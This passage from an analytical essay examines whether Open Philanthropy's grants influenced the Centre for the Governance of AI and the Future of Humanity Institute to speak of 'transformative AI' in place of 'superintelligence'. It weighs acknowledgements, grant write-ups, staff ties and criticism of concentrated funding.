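Dafoe's 2018 agenda has the most visible links to Open Philanthropy. It quotes the funder's definition of transformative AI. Dafoe thanks about forty people, thirteen of them "especially", and those thirteen include Bostrom and two people who worked for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser. In a footnote, Dafoe credits Daniel Dewey, whom Open Philanthropy had engaged to survey the field, with a clear statement of the danger that competition will erode human values. Dafoe's 2020 essay thanks nine people for specific input, including Muehlhauser.

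Acknowledgements show who discussed a text with its author but not what they said. In the superintelligence chapter, Bostrom and colleagues thank Dewey, Muehlhauser and Nick Beckstead, the Open Philanthropy officer who investigated FHI's grants. The chapter still kept "superintelligence" as its subject and in its title, which suggests that comments from the funder's staff were not enough to push a text towards "transformative AI".

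GovAI also sent work to its funder, the Open Philanthropy Project (OPP). GovAI's 2019 report lists internal documents by Garfinkel on arguments about AI risk, "many of which are shared with OPP". Garfinkel was questioning the arguments that had first persuaded people to fund this research. A grantee who wanted to reassure a donor would be unlikely to choose that subject, unless he knew that the donor welcomed doubts. The relationship looks more like one between an adviser and a client, and it gave the researchers a way to change the funder's mind.

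There is slight evidence that wording also passed from GovAI to the funder. GovAI's 2019 description of transformative AI used the phrase "may be as profound". Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, as it appears on the funder's current website, defined transformative AI as software with "at least as profound an impact" on the world's trajectory. He credited the phrasing to his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had adapted Karnofsky's definition. "Profound" is a common word, so this may be a coincidence, but if either organisation borrowed it, the dates suggest that the funder did.

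### What Open Philanthropy wanted

FHI influenced Open Philanthropy before Open Philanthropy gave it any money. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalled that he had once doubted the case for worrying about advanced AI. In 2012 he had assumed that experts probably had good counter-arguments, since so few of them endorsed it. The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* changed his mind most dramatically. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but at least one prominent researcher agreed with its central concern, and the criticisms he saw did not persuade him. Karnofsky also shared a house with Beckstead, who had previously worked at FHI.

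The 2017 grant write-up shows what the funder valued at the time. Beckstead considered *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis of AI risk up to then. He listed a possible increase in Bostrom's output among the grant's main benefits. A researcher who read the write-up to learn how to please the funder would have had good reason to write more about superintelligence.

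The same page lists FHI's "relatively limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy" among the funder's reservations, and adds that the institute's limited technical skill in machine learning might reduce its credibility. FHI's staff reviewed the page before publication, so they knew about both criticisms. Anticipating what the funder wanted could therefore help explain why the group took up policy questions, but not why it would have avoided Bostrom's subject, superintelligence.

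By late 2020 Open Philanthropy had described its preferences more fully. Muehlhauser opened his account with a 1991 study, supported by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations, of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. Carnegie's president arranged for the researchers to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced legislation to help secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser took the episode as an example of how much the governance of a technology can achieve. It also shows a funder choosing experts and introducing them to politicians, which critics might call influence even if supporters saw it as the purpose of the grant.

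Muehlhauser wrote that his organisation funded work it thought would improve the outcome of transformative AI, whether or not the people doing it cared about transformative AI. Much of that work would concern immediate, tractable questions. He also explained why Open Philanthropy often paid for research before supporting a particular policy, using two imaginary grants of $1 million:

- One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. It produces 40 units on average, or one for every $25,000.
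- The other also has a 40% chance of producing 100 units, but a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. It produces only 20 units on average, or one for every $50,000.

The possibility of harm halves the value of the second grant, although it is still twice as likely to help as to hurt. Muehlhauser thought many AI policies carried this risk. For instance, stricter rules in America and Europe might move development to countries with lower safety standards. A funder that reasons this way will want researchers to find out which policies help, and Muehlhauser named GovAI as a grantee doing such work.

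These preferences fit GovAI's publications well. Muehlhauser's examples of helpful work include O'Keefe and colleagues' 2020 work and the paper on data efficiency. But he published his account after the group had done most of this work, and he said the priorities in it overlapped with those in Dafoe's 2020 essay but were not identical. Researchers could have learned the funder's preferences earlier from its grants. By 2019 it was supporting several policy organisations in Washington, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

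### People who moved between the organisations

CSET is an example of how selection and a shared circle can work together. Carrick Flynn, who wrote the superintelligence chapter with two others, had joined CSET by 2020 while still affiliated with GovAI. That year he co-wrote a CSET brief on whether more data gives a country an advantage in military AI. He may have joined because his interests had changed, because he wanted to be closer to government, or because CSET offered him a good job. Whatever his reason, Open Philanthropy's money had helped create a place where someone with his background could work on current policy.

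The funder supported other people who influenced the group's thinking. Muehlhauser's table lists 37 grants made at least partly for AI governance, and the recipients include:

- AI Impacts, which published the case against a sudden jump in AI capabilities;
- George Mason University, for the work of Robin Hanson, another critic of the idea of a sudden takeoff;
- 80,000 Hours, which published the long interviews with Dafoe and Garfinkel.

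It is therefore hard to separate the influence of beliefs from that of funding. If Katja Grace's research at AI Impacts made someone in Oxford doubt a sudden takeoff, an argument changed that person's mind, but Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the research. Funding can change opinions in this way without corrupting anyone. But it makes some arguments easier to find than others, and nobody knows what research would have appeared under a different funder.

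Open Philanthropy probably funded Dafoe because he was already studying the politics of AI. The Yale group that preceded GovAI dated from 2016, and Open Philanthropy first supported his research there in 2017, and later in Oxford. Both grant pages describe his subject as "the global politics of advanced artificial intelligence", and neither uses the phrase "transformative AI". The funder may still have influenced his language, since Karnofsky had published his definition of "transformative AI" before the first grant and Dafoe could have adopted it while hoping for support.

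The ties became closer after the change of emphasis. When GovAI left Oxford in 2021, it created a five-person advisory board, and Garfinkel's note on that year lists Cotra as a member. Her membership came too late to explain texts from 2018, but it is consistent with the two organisations seeking each other's advice.

### Evidence against direct pressure

Dafoe's 2018 agenda set a lower threshold for transformative AI than Open Philanthropy, his funder, did. Open Philanthropy kept its higher threshold, and Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that relatively few people working on AI governance shared its focus. If Dafoe had wanted only to satisfy Open Philanthropy, he could have copied its definition.

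GovAI was introducing itself to the general public when it returned to the higher threshold in 2019, so it had an obvious reason to use a comparison that people would recognise. The return need not have been a belated concession.

Bostrom kept writing about superintelligence at the same institute while Open Philanthropy was its largest known supporter. GovAI thanks Open Philanthropy in its 2020 report, a few paragraphs before listing the superintelligence chapter. This suggests that Open Philanthropy probably did not want the subject dropped. It is weaker evidence about whether researchers adjusted their work to what they thought funders wanted, because Bostrom was famous, directed the institute and, according to the 2017 write-up, already had funding for his own work. A young researcher on a short contract might have been more cautious.

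The chapter does not name Open Philanthropy among its funders, so its authors could evidently find money for work on superintelligence elsewhere and did not have to abandon the subject. But this does not show that Open Philanthropy would have refused to pay for such work, and Beckstead's praise for Bostrom's book suggests that it would not have refused.

By 2024 Open Philanthropy was using its own term, "transformative AI", differently. In a guide to its staff's writings on AI, it described transformative AI as systems that "could match or surpass human intelligence" and dramatically alter civilisation. That description is closer to the language GovAI is supposed to have dropped to please the funder. Usage in 2024 is weak evidence of preferences in 2018, but it is another reason to doubt that Open Philanthropy had a settled objection to talking about superhuman machines.

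### Criticism of concentrated funding

The best-known criticism came from within the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of Cambridge argued that what they called the techno-utopian approach dominated research on existential risk, even though its values were not representative of humanity's. In a post accompanying the paper, Cremer reported that senior scholars had privately warned them that they might lose funding, including from Open Philanthropy, if they criticised leading effective altruists. She and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. They wanted organisations to rely less on a few large donors, and donors to fund critical work.

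Both critics had ties to the group. Cremer worked at the institute that had housed GovAI until that year, and Kemp had written a paper with Cihon about whether international AI governance should be centralised. Their report is evidence that people feared losing funding, but not that anyone lost it. But researchers who believe that a donor punishes dissent may censor themselves even if the donor would have welcomed it.

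Dafoe recognised a milder version of the problem in his 2020 essay, which says that researchers have "grant incentives to tell a compelling, concrete, narrative" about the value of their work. He gave this as a reason why people exaggerate the importance of papers compared with training and connections. The same caution applies to his own argument for field-building, which was likely to appeal to a donor that already funded it.

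Karnofsky had defended selection in general terms in 2016. He thought one of the best things a philanthropist can do is support people who deeply share the philanthropist's values and let them work without a fixed plan. He believed effective altruists were the people most likely to have thought hard about unusual subjects such as AI risk. He cited the conservative legal movement in the United States as a case where this kind of patient support had worked.

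This is a reasonable defence of a single donor's choices, since nobody expects a philanthropist to fund people at random. It is weaker when one donor provides much of a field's money. Researchers who don't share that donor's values may then find no funding, and those who remain may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Open Philanthropy partly answers this in its 2024 guide, which says that it has no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagree. Its funding of both Bostrom and Hanson partly supports this claim. But people who disagree about takeoff can still share the assumptions that Cremer and Kemp were criticising.

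### Why the absence of evidence proves little

As of late 2026, no public document or recollection shows Open Philanthropy asking the group to change its subject or its terms. This is limited evidence that it never asked, because such a request would be unlikely to leave a public trace. Open Philanthropy wrote the grant pages and the grantees reviewed them before publication, and neither had much reason to include an embarrassing condition. Some pages also give little detail about how the funder reached its decision. For the 2020 grant to GovAI, Open Philanthropy explains only that it saw the same basic advantages and drawbacks as before, and that a committee combined its members' judgements to set the amount.

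A programme officer could express a preference in conversation, and a researcher hoping for another grant would have reason not to repeat it. Selection and anticipation would leave even less evidence, because rejected applicants rarely publish their proposals, and researchers who adjust their interests to suit a donor may not notice they are doing it.

Private documents could settle some of this. Comments by Karnofsky and Muehlhauser on Dafoe's 2017 draft would show whether they asked for a change of vocabulary or only corrected a few sentences. Anticipation would be much more plausible if the group's grant applications from 2016 to 2018 used the term "transformative AI" while its other drafts from the same months used "superintelligence". A list of rejected applications would be the best test of selection, because it would show whether Open Philanthropy had turned away good researchers who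 saw the problem differently.
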